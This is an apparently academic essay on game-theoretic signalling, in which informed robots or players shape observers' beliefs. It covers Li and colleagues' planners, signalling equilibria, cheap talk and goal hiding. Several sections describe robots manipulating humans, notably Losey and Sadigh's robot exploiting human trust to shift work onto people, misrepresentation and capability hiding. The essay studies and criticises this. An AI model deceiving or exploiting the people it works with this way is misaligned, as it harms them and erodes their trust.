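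Some learners lose far more than B does. In repeated games, a player's Stackelberg value is the most it can get by committing to a strategy when the other player responds as well as possible. Assos and colleagues explain that a player can guarantee itself this value, and sometimes get much more, against any no-regret learner, meaning one that does about as well over time as the best single action would have. In an example from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), the Stackelberg value is 0, but a player that exploits a learner's reliance on average past results gets about 1 per round. A's gain in the two-move game is similar, because A could not get its cost below 0.25 against a B that knew θ, even by moving first.

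### Three vehicles and a lane

Li and colleagues tested the ρ₂ = 0 case in a simulation where a human driver leads two autonomous vehicles towards a lane that only the driver knows. Each autonomous vehicle tries to follow the driver's lane, keep facing forward and save effort, and has its own Gaussian belief about the lane. Every vehicle controls its acceleration and turning rate. The physical state consists of the three vehicles' two-dimensional positions, headings and speeds, which gives 12 variables, compared with four in the pot-lifting task.

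Across the range of target lanes, the driver had lower regret when it planned around the other vehicles' learning than when it played passively. Li and colleagues present this as empirical support for Proposition 2, but it shows only that such planning did better than passive play. Under Proposition 2, regret measured against complete information should fall to zero or below when the observers' initial estimate is correct. The driver can do better than under passive play just by teaching the other vehicles something true. The proposition's linear update rule also doesn't describe these vehicles, because they steer and use an approximate form of Bayes' rule to update their beliefs.

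The experiment is better evidence about the algorithm. An exact solution, as in the lunar lander, can't do worse than passive play, but an approximate method for a nonlinear game could, and here it found better plans.

### Moving a table

In another simulation, a human and a robot carry a table to a place they both know. Only the human knows the table's desired final angle, and the human also wants to save effort. The table starts at 0.6 radians (about 35 degrees). The robot's belief about the desired angle is Gaussian with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4. Li and colleagues tried true angles of 0.3 and 1.1 radians, again with ρ₂ = 0.

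In both cases, the human's task cost was lower than under passive play, and the table approached the desired angle faster. The human corrected the robot's belief when the true angle was 1.1, but when it was 0.3, the human achieved the lower cost even though the robot's belief approached the truth more slowly than under passive play.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the table's starting angle. At 0.6, the table is already close to 0.3, so the human saves effort by doing the task without correcting the robot. When the table starts far from the desired angle, correcting the robot is worth the effort.

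This is plausible, but the two cases differ in more than the distance the table has to turn, which is 0.3 radians in one and 0.5 in the other. The error in the robot's initial belief is 0.2 radians in the first case and 1.0 in the second, and its direction differs too. A robot that expects a final angle of 0.1 will presumably turn the table down from 0.6. This is the wrong direction if the human wants 1.1, but the right one if the human wants 0.3, and the robot may then even turn the table harder than it would if it knew the truth. So the human may have left the error alone because it was useful, at least until the table got close to 0.3. To separate these explanations, one could keep the starting angle at 0.6 and the desired angle at 0.3, and move the robot's initial belief from 0.1 to 0.5. The error would be just as large, but the robot would expect to turn the table less than the human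 wants.

### Leaving an error alone and creating one

The human in the furniture simulation did not give the robot a new false belief. The robot was wrong from the start and slowly became less wrong. In the two-move game with a correct initial estimate, A made B wrong. Passive play is a useful baseline for separating these cases:

- Demonstration brings the estimate closer to θ than passive play would.
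- Withheld correction leaves more of an existing error in place than passive play would.
- Misrepresentation moves the estimate further from θ than it was before.

The same informed player can do all of these without any change in its goal or its costs. In the two-move game with b = ½, θ = 1 and α = 0.5, only B's initial estimate has to change. The figures in brackets are for passive play:

| B's initial estimate | A plays | B's new estimate | A pays | B pays | Type of influence |
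|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.529 (0.563) | 0.042 (0.063) | Demonstration |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.06 (1.00) | 0.235 (0.250) | 0.001 (0) | Misrepresentation |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 1.29 (1.25) | 0.132 (0.141) | 0.022 (0.016) | Withheld correction |

In every row, A pushes B's estimate up towards 2, the value that would suit A best. If B starts from 0, this also brings B closer to the truth, and B benefits. If B starts from 1.5, an honest action by A would correct half of B's error, but A's actual action corrects slightly less. In this second case, A does better than with complete information even under passive play, because it benefits from an error it did not cause.

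Philosophers make similar distinctions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Mahon points out that people can deceive without saying anything, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as though going on holiday in order to catch a thief. Following Chisholm and Feehan, Mahon distinguishes causing someone to acquire a false belief, causing them to keep one they would otherwise have lost, and merely allowing them to keep one. Misrepresentation is the first of these. Withheld correction, as defined here, is closer to causing someone to keep a false belief than to allowing it, because the observer would have learned more if the informed player had played passively. An informed player that plays passively with a slow learner only allows the error to continue.

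Many philosophers also hold that deception must be intentional. A planning algorithm may not intend anything, but we can still test whether its plan depends on the observer being misled, by fixing the sequence of the observer's estimates so that the informed player's actions can't affect it. In the two-move game, A would then play exactly 1, so A plays the extra 0.118 only to change B's estimate. If the human's plan in the furniture simulation stayed the same under this test, the robot's slow learning would be a side effect of saving effort, as Li and colleagues suggest. If the plan changed, the human would have been using the robot's mistake.

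### Who benefits

Li and colleagues present their method as a way to improve coordination and overall system performance, and the lander's autopilot and the silver arm did benefit. But the objective includes only the informed player's cost, so the observers' costs are not guaranteed to fall.

A small mistake does the observer little harm, because its action is still close to a best reply. B therefore loses only 0.0009 when A gains 0.015, and the sum of their costs falls. In the two-move game, A can affect B only by causing such a mistake. In most games, the informed player's actions also affect the observer directly, and a change in them can help or hurt the observer much more.

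In an earlier model with almost the same structure, the observer's loss is large. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), the robot is the informed player and the human is a "trusting" observer, who assumes that the robot is following its complete-information policy. In the paper's example, they set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't carry plates at the same time. Each player's reward is the number of plates on the table at the end, minus a penalty for each round equal to a weight times the square of the number of plates that player carried. The weight is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the human.

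| | Robot carries | Human carries | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot exploits the human's trust | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot carries only one plate, which makes carrying plates look hard for it. If the human initially considers all weights between 0 and 1.5 equally likely, the mean estimate becomes 0.67, more than three times the true value. The human then carries two plates. The robot gains 0.4, the human loses 2, and the table is one plate short. Part of the human's loss depends on the baseline, because Losey and Sadigh assume that the robot does all the carrying under complete information. If the human did it all, which is also an equilibrium, the human's reward would be 2, the same as under the false estimate.

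Losey and Sadigh also simulated a human and a robot pushing a table to a goal, and both had lower costs than under the complete-information policy. The robot began by pushing the table away from the goal, which raised the human's estimate of how much the robot disliked effort and led the human to take over. Losey and Sadigh describe the human as misled. However, the human's estimate of the robot's effort weight started at around 0.1, and the true value was around 5, so raising it at first made it more accurate, and the shared benefit may have come from demonstration.

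The paper's test with people provides some evidence that observers don't notice this kind of influence. Ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum together with a robot. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person to take over. With the second version, people put in more effort (p < 0.001) and the pendulum spent less time upright (p < 0.05). They felt they understood the two versions about equally well (5.05 and 5.45 on a seven-point scale), but they were much less inclined to think the second one shared their goal of keeping the pendulum upright (3.45 compared with 5.60).

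The volunteers were partly right about this. The second robot shared their goal of an upright pendulum, but it was also meant to make the person do the work, and one survey item was about whether the robot's objective differed from theirs. Losey and Sadigh wrote its behaviour by hand, inspired by their model, so the study doesn't test the plans the model would produce. They see a use for such robots in rehabilitation, where machines often help too much and patients need to make the effort themselves. A patient might well agree to that in advance, but the volunteers had no such choice, and the task went worse for them.

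A designer who wants to protect observers could add their costs to the informed player's objective. In the two-move game with b = ½ and a correct initial estimate, minimising the sum of both players' costs leads A to play 1.111 instead of 1.118, a small change because B loses very little from a small error. The demonstration cost penalises the false estimate more directly, but Li and colleagues use a squared penalty, which is also almost flat near the truth. A plays 1.095 with a weight of ρ₂ = 1 and 1.035 with ρ₂ = 10, and no finite weight brings A's move down to 1. A penalty on the plain distance |θ̂ − θ| would do so at any weight of 0.5 or more, because the penalty for even the smallest false impression would be at least as large as A's gain from it. However, the problem would no longer be quadratic, so the Riccati equation would not solve it directly.

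## Observers who expect to be influenced

In the two-move game with b = ½, A gained by exaggerating because B kept taking its moves at face value. An experienced observer might give those moves less weight. For example, a driver who has often seen cars speed up early to claim a gap will learn that speeding up doesn't necessarily mean the other driver is in much of a hurry. The informed player then has to plan for this skepticism, and the observer has to predict how the informed player will adjust.

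### Beliefs and strategies that fit together

Game theorists look for strategies and beliefs that neither player has a reason to revise. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, a set of lecture notes, defines perfect Bayesian equilibrium for games in which an informed player acts once and an observer then responds. Applied to A and B, it has three conditions:

- For every θ, A's move minimises A's cost, given how B responds to each possible move.
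- After any move that A makes for some θ, B's belief follows from A's strategy by Bayes' rule, and B's response is optimal given that belief.
- After any move that A never makes, B's response is optimal for some belief, which can be any belief at all.

In a separating equilibrium, A makes a different move for each θ, so B learns θ exactly. In a pooling equilibrium, A makes the same move for every θ, so B learns nothing. Other equilibria fall in between, and in these B learns something but not everything.

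The observers in the model of Li and colleagues don't satisfy the second condition, because they interpret every action as passive play.

### Paying to be believed

If B expects exaggeration, A's move can still be informative, as long as exaggerating lowers the payoff of some types of A more than others. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains this with an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. One group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't change their worth, but y units of it cost the first group y and the second group y/2.

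Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants choose either y* units or none. The less productive group chooses none if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive group chooses y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and the applicants' choices then confirm the employer's beliefs. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

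In this example, the education is wasted. Without it, the employer would pay everyone a wage equal to the average productivity, and both groups would be better off if the less productive group made up less than half of the applicants.

A's move in the two-move game works like education, because the cost of moving further depends on θ. At u = 10, a small extra step to the right adds almost nothing to the cost if θ is 10, but adds about ten times the length of the step if θ is 5.

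### A revealing equilibrium of the two-move game

Suppose θ can be any real number, and B expects A to play u = kθ for some k other than zero. B infers that θ is u/k and plays v = bu/k. A knows this and minimises

(u − θ)² + (bu/k − θ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(u − θ) + (b/k)(bu/k − θ) = 0

B's expectation is right only if the solution is u = kθ. Substituting this, dividing by θ and multiplying by k gives

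k² − k − b(1 − b) = 0

so k = (1 ± √(1 + 4b(1 − b)))/2. A's cost is (k − 1)²θ² + (1 − b)²θ². The second term is what A pays under complete information, and the first is the price of distorting its own move.

At b = 1, the natural solution is k = 1. A plays θ, B believes it, and neither pays anything. (The other root, 0, would reveal nothing.) At b = ½, k is about 1.207, so A exaggerates by a fifth, B divides by 1.207 and recovers the true θ, and A pays 0.293θ². For θ = 1, this compares with the other kinds of observer as follows:

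| What B does | A's best move | B's estimate | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows θ already | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Takes A's move as θ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Divides A's move by 1.207 | 1.207 | 1 | 0.293 | 0 |

A exaggerates about as much in the last row as in the row above, but now it loses by doing so. Stopping would still be a mistake, because if A honestly played 1, B would divide by 1.207 and conclude that θ is only 0.83, and A's cost would rise to 0.343. If A could convince B in advance that it will play honestly, A's cost would fall to 0.25. But once B believed this, A would want to play 1.2.

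The equation has a second solution at b = ½, k ≈ −0.207. A moves slightly left when its goal is on the right, and B correctly infers that the goal is on the right. A's loss is 1.707θ², which A can't reduce by changing only its own strategy. If A moved to 1 for θ = 1, B would conclude that θ is −4.8 and play −2.4. This solution satisfies all the conditions for an equilibrium, though it is hard to see why anyone would expect such behaviour.

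When b is negative, B responds to a larger estimate by moving further in the direction A dislikes, so A understates θ. At b = −0.2, the solutions are k = 0.6 and k = 0.4, with costs of 1.6θ² and 1.8θ², compared with 1.44θ² under complete information. Below about −0.207 there is no real solution. The more A understates, the more B scales up what it sees, which gives A a reason to understate further. At b = −½, if B expects k = 1, A's best choice is 0.4. If B expects 0.4, A's best choice is about −0.1, and if B expects −0.1, A's best choice is about 0.22. B's expectation never matches A's best choice, and A may prefer to conceal its goal.

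### When talk is cheap

A could also tell B its goal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theories of direct communication into two groups. In one, players can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, called cheap talk, they can say anything without penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982) pioneered the second approach in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They proved that in equilibrium the informed player in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains its information.

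Suppose A sends a message instead of moving, so its only cost is (v − θ)². Let b be ½, and let B consider all values of θ between 0 and 12 equally likely. If B believed exact reports, A would report twice the true value whenever it could. But B can believe a report of whether θ is below or above 2. After "below", the mean of θ is 1 and B plays 0.5. After "above", the mean is 7 and B plays 3.5. These two responses are equally far from 2, so A prefers 0.5 when θ is below 2 and 3.5 when it is above, and has no reason to lie.

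Crawford and Sobel also show that the observer does better when the two players' preferences are more similar, if the players coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. At b = 1, B can believe whatever A says, and A never needs to signal through its movements.

*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) connects the two kinds of signal. The informed player can send messages without penalty and also has a second channel on which misreporting is penalized. As the penalty shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk.

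The two-move game behaves differently because A can move as far as it likes. Suppose A pays w(u − θ)² for its own move, so that a small w makes exaggeration cheap. The condition becomes k² − k − b(1 − b)/w = 0. At b = ½, the larger root gives:

| Weight w on A's own move | k | A's total cost for θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 0.384 |
| 0.01 | 5.52 | 0.455 |

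Under complete information, A's cost is 0.25 in every row. As the penalty for exaggeration falls, B has to discount it more and A has to exaggerate more to be understood, so the total waste grows. As w approaches zero, A's cost approaches 0.5, twice the complete-information cost. A robot with a small penalty for exaggerating may therefore waste more effort on it than one with a large penalty.

### Moves that nobody expected

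In the linear equilibrium, θ can be any real number, so every move is the right one for some θ and B can always apply Bayes' rule. In many other equilibria, A never makes some moves, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what B should believe after seeing one. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, identify this as the reason signalling games typically have so many equilibria.

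The two-move game shows how strange the results can be. Let b be ½, and let B's prior for θ have a mean of 0. Suppose A plays 0 whatever its goal, and B also plays 0. If A ever plays some other u, B concludes that θ is −2u and plays −u. A's cost is then

(u − θ)² + (−u − θ)² = 2u² + 2θ²

which is lowest at u = 0 for every θ. This is a pooling equilibrium, and it costs A 2θ², nearly seven times as much as the revealing one. B's belief is absurd, since it takes a move to the right as proof of a goal on the left. But A never makes such a move, so B never finds out.

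Cho and Kreps propose restrictions on such beliefs. Under the best known, the intuitive criterion, the observer considers who could gain from the unexpected move. In Spence's example, suppose y* is 1.5 and an applicant has 1.2 units of education. A less productive applicant would get at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, less than the 1 available without education. A more productive applicant would get 1.4 instead of the usual 1.25. The employer should therefore conclude that this applicant is productive and pay 2, so the criterion rules out the equilibrium with y* = 1.5. The same argument eliminates every y* above 1, leaving only the lowest level of education that separates the groups.

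The criterion is less powerful in other games. Wolitzky notes that the argument against pooling fails in Spence's model with three or more types, although a stricter criterion due to Banks and Sobel still works. The intuitive criterion doesn't remove the pooling equilibrium of the two-move game either. After u = 5, it rules out only goals between about −12.1 and 2.1. B can split its belief between goals below and above this range, keep the mean at −10, and respond as before.

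There is also an objection to the criterion's reasoning, which treats an unexpected move as if the player had made a speech along with it ("only someone like me could gain from this"). Wolitzky describes this objection, known to economists as the Stiglitz critique. It holds that if players can make such speeches, the speeches should be part of the game. Some newer approaches avoid the problem. One derives the observer's beliefs from a model of how players learn, in which they try every move at some point. Another lowers observers' payoffs when they observe, so they don't try to detect moves that never happen.

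An older solution is to add noise to what the observer sees, so that no observation is impossible. This suits robots and drivers, who never see each other's actions exactly. Suppose θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and B sees A's move with added Gaussian noise of variance r. B then uses the Gaussian rule, but with a gain of G = k/(k² + r), where k is the slope that A really uses. A's best reply is linear too, and the two fit together when

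k = (1 + bG)/(1 + b²G²)

For any r above zero, this has a solution for every b, including values below −0.207. At b = −½, k is about 0.72 when r = 1 and about 0.02 when r = 0.01, so in the second case A reveals almost nothing. Noise restores the equilibrium because it limits how much B can infer from a small movement.

### Signalling over many steps

In a longer game, the informed player also has to consider how each action will affect the interpretation of later ones. Each strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far. If two players choose between two actions at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after ten steps. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, point out that, in addition to this growth, beliefs and strategies depend on each other, so all steps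 have to be solved together.

They avoid this problem by looking only for equilibria in which players ignore most of the history. Each player's action depends on its own current type and on a public belief about everyone's types, which all players can calculate because it uses only the actions that everyone has seen. This belief becomes part of the state, as in the planning problem of Li and colleagues, but it now has to agree with what the players do. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in a zero-sum stopping game with asymmetric foresight* (2026) had to develop its own definition of equilibrium for a game in which players decide when to stop, because none in the literature fitted.

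Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, apply the method to linear-quadratic-Gaussian games, which are linear-quadratic games with Gaussian uncertainty. Each of two players has a private type that drifts over time. Write θₜ for one player's type at step t. The player uses a linear strategy

uₜ = Lₜθₜ + mₜ

where Lₜ plays the part of k in the two-move game, and mₜ depends on the public estimates. If the public belief about θₜ is normal with mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ, it remains normal after the action. The updated mean is

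μₜ + Gₜ(uₜ − Lₜμₜ − mₜ), with Gₜ = ΣₜLₜᵀ(LₜΣₜLₜᵀ)⁻¹

and the drift then shifts it and adds new uncertainty. This is a Kalman filter without measurement noise, since the players see each other's actions exactly. With one action and one parameter, Gₜ is 1/Lₜ, and the observer recovers the type just as B does by calculating u/k.

In the Gaussian rule of Li and colleagues, the slope comes from the complete-information game, whatever the informed player really does. Here it comes from the player's equilibrium strategy, so the strategy determines how much the observer learns. The players find their strategies in two passes:

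1. The backward pass starts at the last step. For every possible pair of covariances, it finds slopes L such that each player's strategy is a best reply when the other player interprets its actions using those same slopes. L appears on both sides of this equation, as k did above. The solution determines the cost of each belief to each player, which is needed for the step before.
2. The forward pass starts from the prior belief. The players look up the slopes for the current covariances, act, update the belief with the Kalman filter, and look up the slopes for the next step.

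The costs in the backward pass remain quadratic in a player's own type and the public means, so the slopes depend only on the covariances. This makes the calculation much smaller than it would be for arbitrary beliefs.

The numerical examples show that a player may reveal only part of its type. In one, each player has a single action and a type with two components that persist equally from step to step. In equilibrium, L gives both components the same weight, −1.062, so the action reveals only their sum. The reported covariances imply that the difference between the components has a variance of about 10.5, the same as if the observer had never seen any actions.

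In another example, each player has two actions, enough to reveal both of its components. The player whose components persist at different rates, 0.9 and 0.8, reveals both, while the player whose components persist at the same rate again reveals only their sum. The examples describe a steady state, and Vasal and Anastasopoulos assume without proof that their method extends to games that go on forever.

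They also have no general proof that the backward pass has a solution. Even the simple two-move game with b = −½ and no noise has no linear equilibrium.

The problem is harder when the players' private information is related, for example when each has its own noisy measurement of the same quantity. Each player then has to estimate the other's estimate, and so on. *Linear Equilibria for Dynamic LQG Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) shows that this chain stops at the second step in its model, because a player's estimate of another's estimate is a publicly known linear function of its own. But the quantities in the filter now depend on the players' actions, so they can't be calculated in advance.

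### Fixed learners or equilibrium observers

Li and colleagues say that earlier methods for games with incomplete information "do not scale" to nonlinear games with many continuous states, actions and goals. With a fixed update rule, they could solve a problem as large as the three-vehicle simulation. The equilibrium method of Vasal and Anastasopoulos requires linear dynamics and has to solve an equation for every possible covariance.

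Besides the difficulty of computation, there is the difficulty of predicting other players' strategies. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) points out that players in a game, unlike members of a team, choose their strategies privately, so each has to form beliefs about the others' strategies. To divide A's move by 1.207, B has to know A's costs and know that A expects B to discount the move. B also has to expect the right equilibrium. If B expects the one with k = −0.207 and A plays 1.207 for θ = 1, A's cost is about 15.4.

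Spence's employer can learn what education indicates about productivity because it hires repeatedly and later sees how productive its workers are. Its beliefs settle once new hires are as productive as it expects. A driver at a merge gets much worse feedback, because the other driver is usually a stranger and the first driver doesn't learn, even afterwards, how much of a hurry they were in. A simple update rule may therefore describe many human drivers better than equilibrium does, at least while exaggerating robots are rare.

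The argument for equilibrium is that observers may adapt once others exploit them. Suppose a manufacturer sells many cars that exaggerate their movements by a fifth. At first, other drivers assume the movements are not exaggerated, and each car's loss is 0.20 in the two-move game with b = ½. Once the other drivers have learned to divide by 1.2, each car's loss is 0.29, above the 0.25 it would be if everyone played honestly and expected honesty. A test against a fixed learner would show only the initial gain.

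In equilibrium, the informed player can't gain by making observers systematically wrong. When observers know the strategy and use Bayes' rule, their estimates may be too high for some goals and too low for others, but the errors average to zero under the prior. A player can still hide its goal. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026), for example, different types act alike at first and reveal themselves later.

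The type of observer sometimes has a larger effect on who gains than on what the informed player should do. At b = ½, A plays 1.2 against an observer that takes A's move at face value and 1.207 against an equilibrium observer, so planning for the wrong one makes A worse off by less than 0.0001. Planning for the wrong observer matters more when A exaggerates to help a slow learner, since an equilibrium observer at b = 1 needs no help.

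Limiting the rounds of reasoning is a possible compromise. At b = ½, if B first takes A's move at face value, A plays 1.2. If B anticipates this and divides A's move by 1.2, A's best reply is already 1.2071, which matches the equilibrium to four decimal places. At b = −½, as shown above, further rounds of reasoning don't converge.

In *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) use a similar shortcut for zero-sum games where both players see the state through noisy sensors. Each player assumes that the other's estimate of the state equals its own, which cuts off the chain of beliefs about beliefs. Their algorithm alternates between updating the estimates and updating the strategies until both stop changing. The result is only an approximate equilibrium, and they call the assumption of equal estimates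 their most restrictive. It still preserves the main difficulty of these games, which is that each player's actions affect what the other believes.

Equilibrium is also easier to compute in some games than in the general case. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* explains that in zero-sum games where one player has I possible goals, that player never needs to randomise among more than I actions at any point, and the other player never needs more than I + 1. These bounds have made it possible to solve large games, including a model of football. However, the approach relies on a limited number of possible goals and on directly opposed interests, and Li and colleagues assume neither.

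An experiment could test whether people take a robot's movements at face value or learn to discount exaggeration. Participants would first spend many rounds with a robot that exaggerates its goal by a fifth, with feedback about the true goal. The robot would then stop exaggerating without warning. People who take movements at face value would judge its goal correctly right away, while those who had learned to discount exaggeration would at first underestimate it by about a sixth.

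## Hiding a goal when interests conflict

When b is strongly negative, the two-move game has no linear equilibrium in which A reveals its goal, and A may do better by hiding it. Suppose θ is 10 or −10 with equal probability, and A plays u = 0 in either case. B learns nothing about θ, so it plays b times the prior mean, which is 0. Both moves miss A's target by 10, and each miss adds 100 to A's loss.

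| b | A pays if it plays θ openly | A pays if it hides | B pays if A hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 25 | 200 | 25 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| −½ | 225 | 200 | 25 |
| −1 | 400 | 200 | 100 |

Hiding gives A a smaller loss than revealing its goal when (1 − b)² is above 2, or b is below about −0.41. At b = −½, hiding is also an equilibrium, and B's beliefs after an unexpected move can be reasonable. If A moves right to u, where u is no more than 5, B can conclude that the mean of θ is 2u and play −u. A's loss is then 200 + 2u² whichever goal it has. If A moves more than 5, B can be certain of the goal, and A's loss is at least 225. A therefore stays at 0, where its loss is 200.

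### Using information gives it away

Aumann and Maschler studied how long an informed player should hide what it knows. As Sorin recounts in *Reviews and Comments*, they wrote the theory between 1966 and 1968 in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which few people could obtain until a book appeared in 1995. In their basic model, two players repeat a zero-sum game many times. Chance picks one of two versions of the game, a or b, and only the informed player learns which. The players see each other's actions, but the uninformed player doesn't see the payoffs, which would reveal the version.

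*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) works through the standard two-by-two example, in which the informed player picks Top or Bottom and the observer picks Left or Right. The informed player gains 1 from Top and Left in version a, 1 from Bottom and Right in version b, and nothing otherwise.

The informed player's obvious plan is to play Top in version a and Bottom in version b. If the two versions are equally likely, this gains ½ on average in the first round. But that first move reveals the version, so in every later round the observer plays the column that gives the informed player 0.

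The informed player can instead ignore its information. Let p be the probability that the observer gives to version a. If the informed player picks Top with probability 1 − p in both versions, its actions reveal nothing about which version is being played. When the observer plays Left, the informed player gains 1 if the version is a and it has picked Top, which has probability p(1 − p). Its probability of gaining 1 is the same when the observer plays Right. At even odds, hiding is therefore worth ¼ per round, however long the game lasts.

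In a game of T rounds, the informed player can do slightly better by hiding what it knows until the last round and then using it, for a total of (T − 1)/4 + ½. Revealing the information then does no harm because the other player has no later round in which to use it.

If every payoff changes sign, revealing becomes the best policy. The informed player now loses 1 when the players choose Top and Left in version a, or Bottom and Right in version b. The informed player can avoid every loss by playing Bottom in version a and Top in version b, even though the observer learns the version immediately. If the informed player ignored the information, the average payoff per round would be −p(1 − p), a loss of ¼ when the two versions are equally likely.

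### The concave envelope

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both cases and those in between. Let u(p) be the most the informed player can guarantee per round without revealing anything, when the observer's belief is p. The concave envelope of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is never below u, like a string pulled tight over the graph. In a long game, the value per round is cav u at the prior belief.

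In the first example, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so the envelope is u itself and the informed player should hide what it knows. In the second, u(p) = −p(1 − p) is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative in between. The envelope is therefore 0 everywhere, and the informed player achieves this value by revealing everything.

The string can also touch the graph at points between full ignorance and certainty. Renault gives an example with three columns, where the first number in each cell is the payoff in version a and the second is the payoff in version b:

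| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |

At even odds, the informed player gets 0 by hiding, because the observer can play Right. It also gets 0 by revealing everything, because the observer can play Middle in version a and Left in version b. The informed player does better by revealing a little. It chooses Top with probability ¾ in version a and ¼ in version b, and then keeps playing the chosen row. If the observer sees Top, its belief in version a rises to ¾. The three columns then give the informed player 3, 1 and 1 on average, so it gets at least 1 per round. The same holds for Bottom by symmetry.

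This works because the informed player can split the observer's belief into any set of beliefs that average to the prior. The informed player can't do better than the envelope in the long run. The observer's future beliefs must average to the current belief, so the belief can't keep changing forever, and once it settles, the informed player is in effect revealing nothing. Renault's bound for the first example at even odds is ¼ + 1/√T per round, or 0.35 for a game of 100 rounds.

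The observer can hold the informed player to this value without knowing the informed player's strategy, which a Bayesian observer would need to interpret the informed player's actions. In the first example, the observer tracks what the informed player would have earned on average so far in each version of the game, and chooses columns that push both averages down towards ¼. Bluffing can't defeat this method because the method doesn't use beliefs.

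Using information reveals it only if the observer is watching. In *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players*, each observer plays briefly and would have to give up some payoff to see what the informed player does. None of them looks, so the informed player can use its knowledge freely. A patient observer would look occasionally. The goal may also change during play. In *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019), the observer's belief drifts towards a long-run average whenever the informed player stays silent, and the informed player does best by staying silent at some beliefs and disclosing at others. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the theorem to a wider class of long-run payoffs. The informed player can still guarantee itself the concave envelope, but the observer can't always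 prevent it from getting more.

### The moment to stop hiding

A's cost from hiding usually rises as a task nears its end. Suppose the two-move game with b = −½ runs for four rounds and the weight w on A's own move rises from ½ to 1, 2 and 4. A's cost from hiding in each round is 100w + 100, or 150, 200, 300 and 500. If A makes an open move, its cost is 225 in that round and every later one, because B then knows θ.

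| Rounds in which A hides | A's total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 1 | 825 |
| 2 | 800 |
| 3 | 875 |
| 4 | 1,150 |

A should hide for two rounds and then play openly. Control theorists have found the same pattern in continuous time. *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) gives a solution to Hexner's game, where the evader has a private target at −1 or 1. Both players first steer as if the target were at 0, and at a critical time the informed player turns towards the real target. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* numerically recovers a critical time of about 0.5 in a game of length 1.

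The best time to reveal a goal can instead depend on where the players are, as in the same paper's example of a drone with two possible landing zones and an opponent that pursues it. The drone can re-solve the rest of the game at each step, which takes about 72 milliseconds on average. Re-solving lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.105 over 1,600 runs in which random disturbances affected the opponent's velocity, though single runs varied by more than three times that amount.

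### Hiding a capability

In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) show how a player can calculate when the informed player's type is revealed. The informed player hides a capability instead of a goal, since its two possible types have the same goal but differ in how strongly their controls move them. The game is zero-sum, and the informed player maximises a cost that the observer minimises.

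The observer sees how the informed player moves, but not how much effort the movement takes, so one type can imitate the other exactly by adjusting its effort. Until the revelation time s, both types move the same way and the observer's belief stays at the prior. From s onwards, each type plays its complete-information equilibrium policy, and the observer knows which type it faces.

Milzman and Maity solve the game backwards:

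1. For each type k, they solve an ordinary Riccati equation from the end of the game T back to s. It gives a matrix Pₖ(s), and xᵀPₖ(s)x is the value of the rest of the game from state x.
2. They average these matrices using the prior probabilities, P̄(s) = π₁P₁(s) + π₂P₂(s). Both types have followed the same path, so they are in the same state x at time s.
3. They solve a second Riccati equation from s back to 0, with P̄(s) as its end condition. The price of the informed player's effort in this equation is an average over the two types.
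4. The second solution, M, gives the expected value x₀ᵀM(0)x₀ for that choice of s. The informed player picks the s with the highest value.

The third equation contains the first two, so the problem reduces to a search over a single number, s. When the dynamics and costs don't change over time, Milzman and Maity derive the slope of the value with respect to s, which speeds up the search.

The paper applies the method to a pursuit in the plane that lasts 10 time units. The pursuer is the observer and starts at (0, 0), while the evader starts at (1, 10). Each type of evader is 1.5 times as effective along one axis as along the other, and the pursuer considers both types equally likely. During the game, the pursuer's effectiveness falls from about 1.0 to 0.2 and the evader's rises from about 0.15 to 0.8, with the change centred on time 5.

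Hiding makes movement less efficient because both types have to move alike. Ignoring the change over time, the effort needed to move at speed 1 along an axis is 1/1.5² = 0.44 for the type that favours it and 1 for the other. Averaged over the two types, the effort is 0.72 on both axes, so neither type can take full advantage of its better direction.

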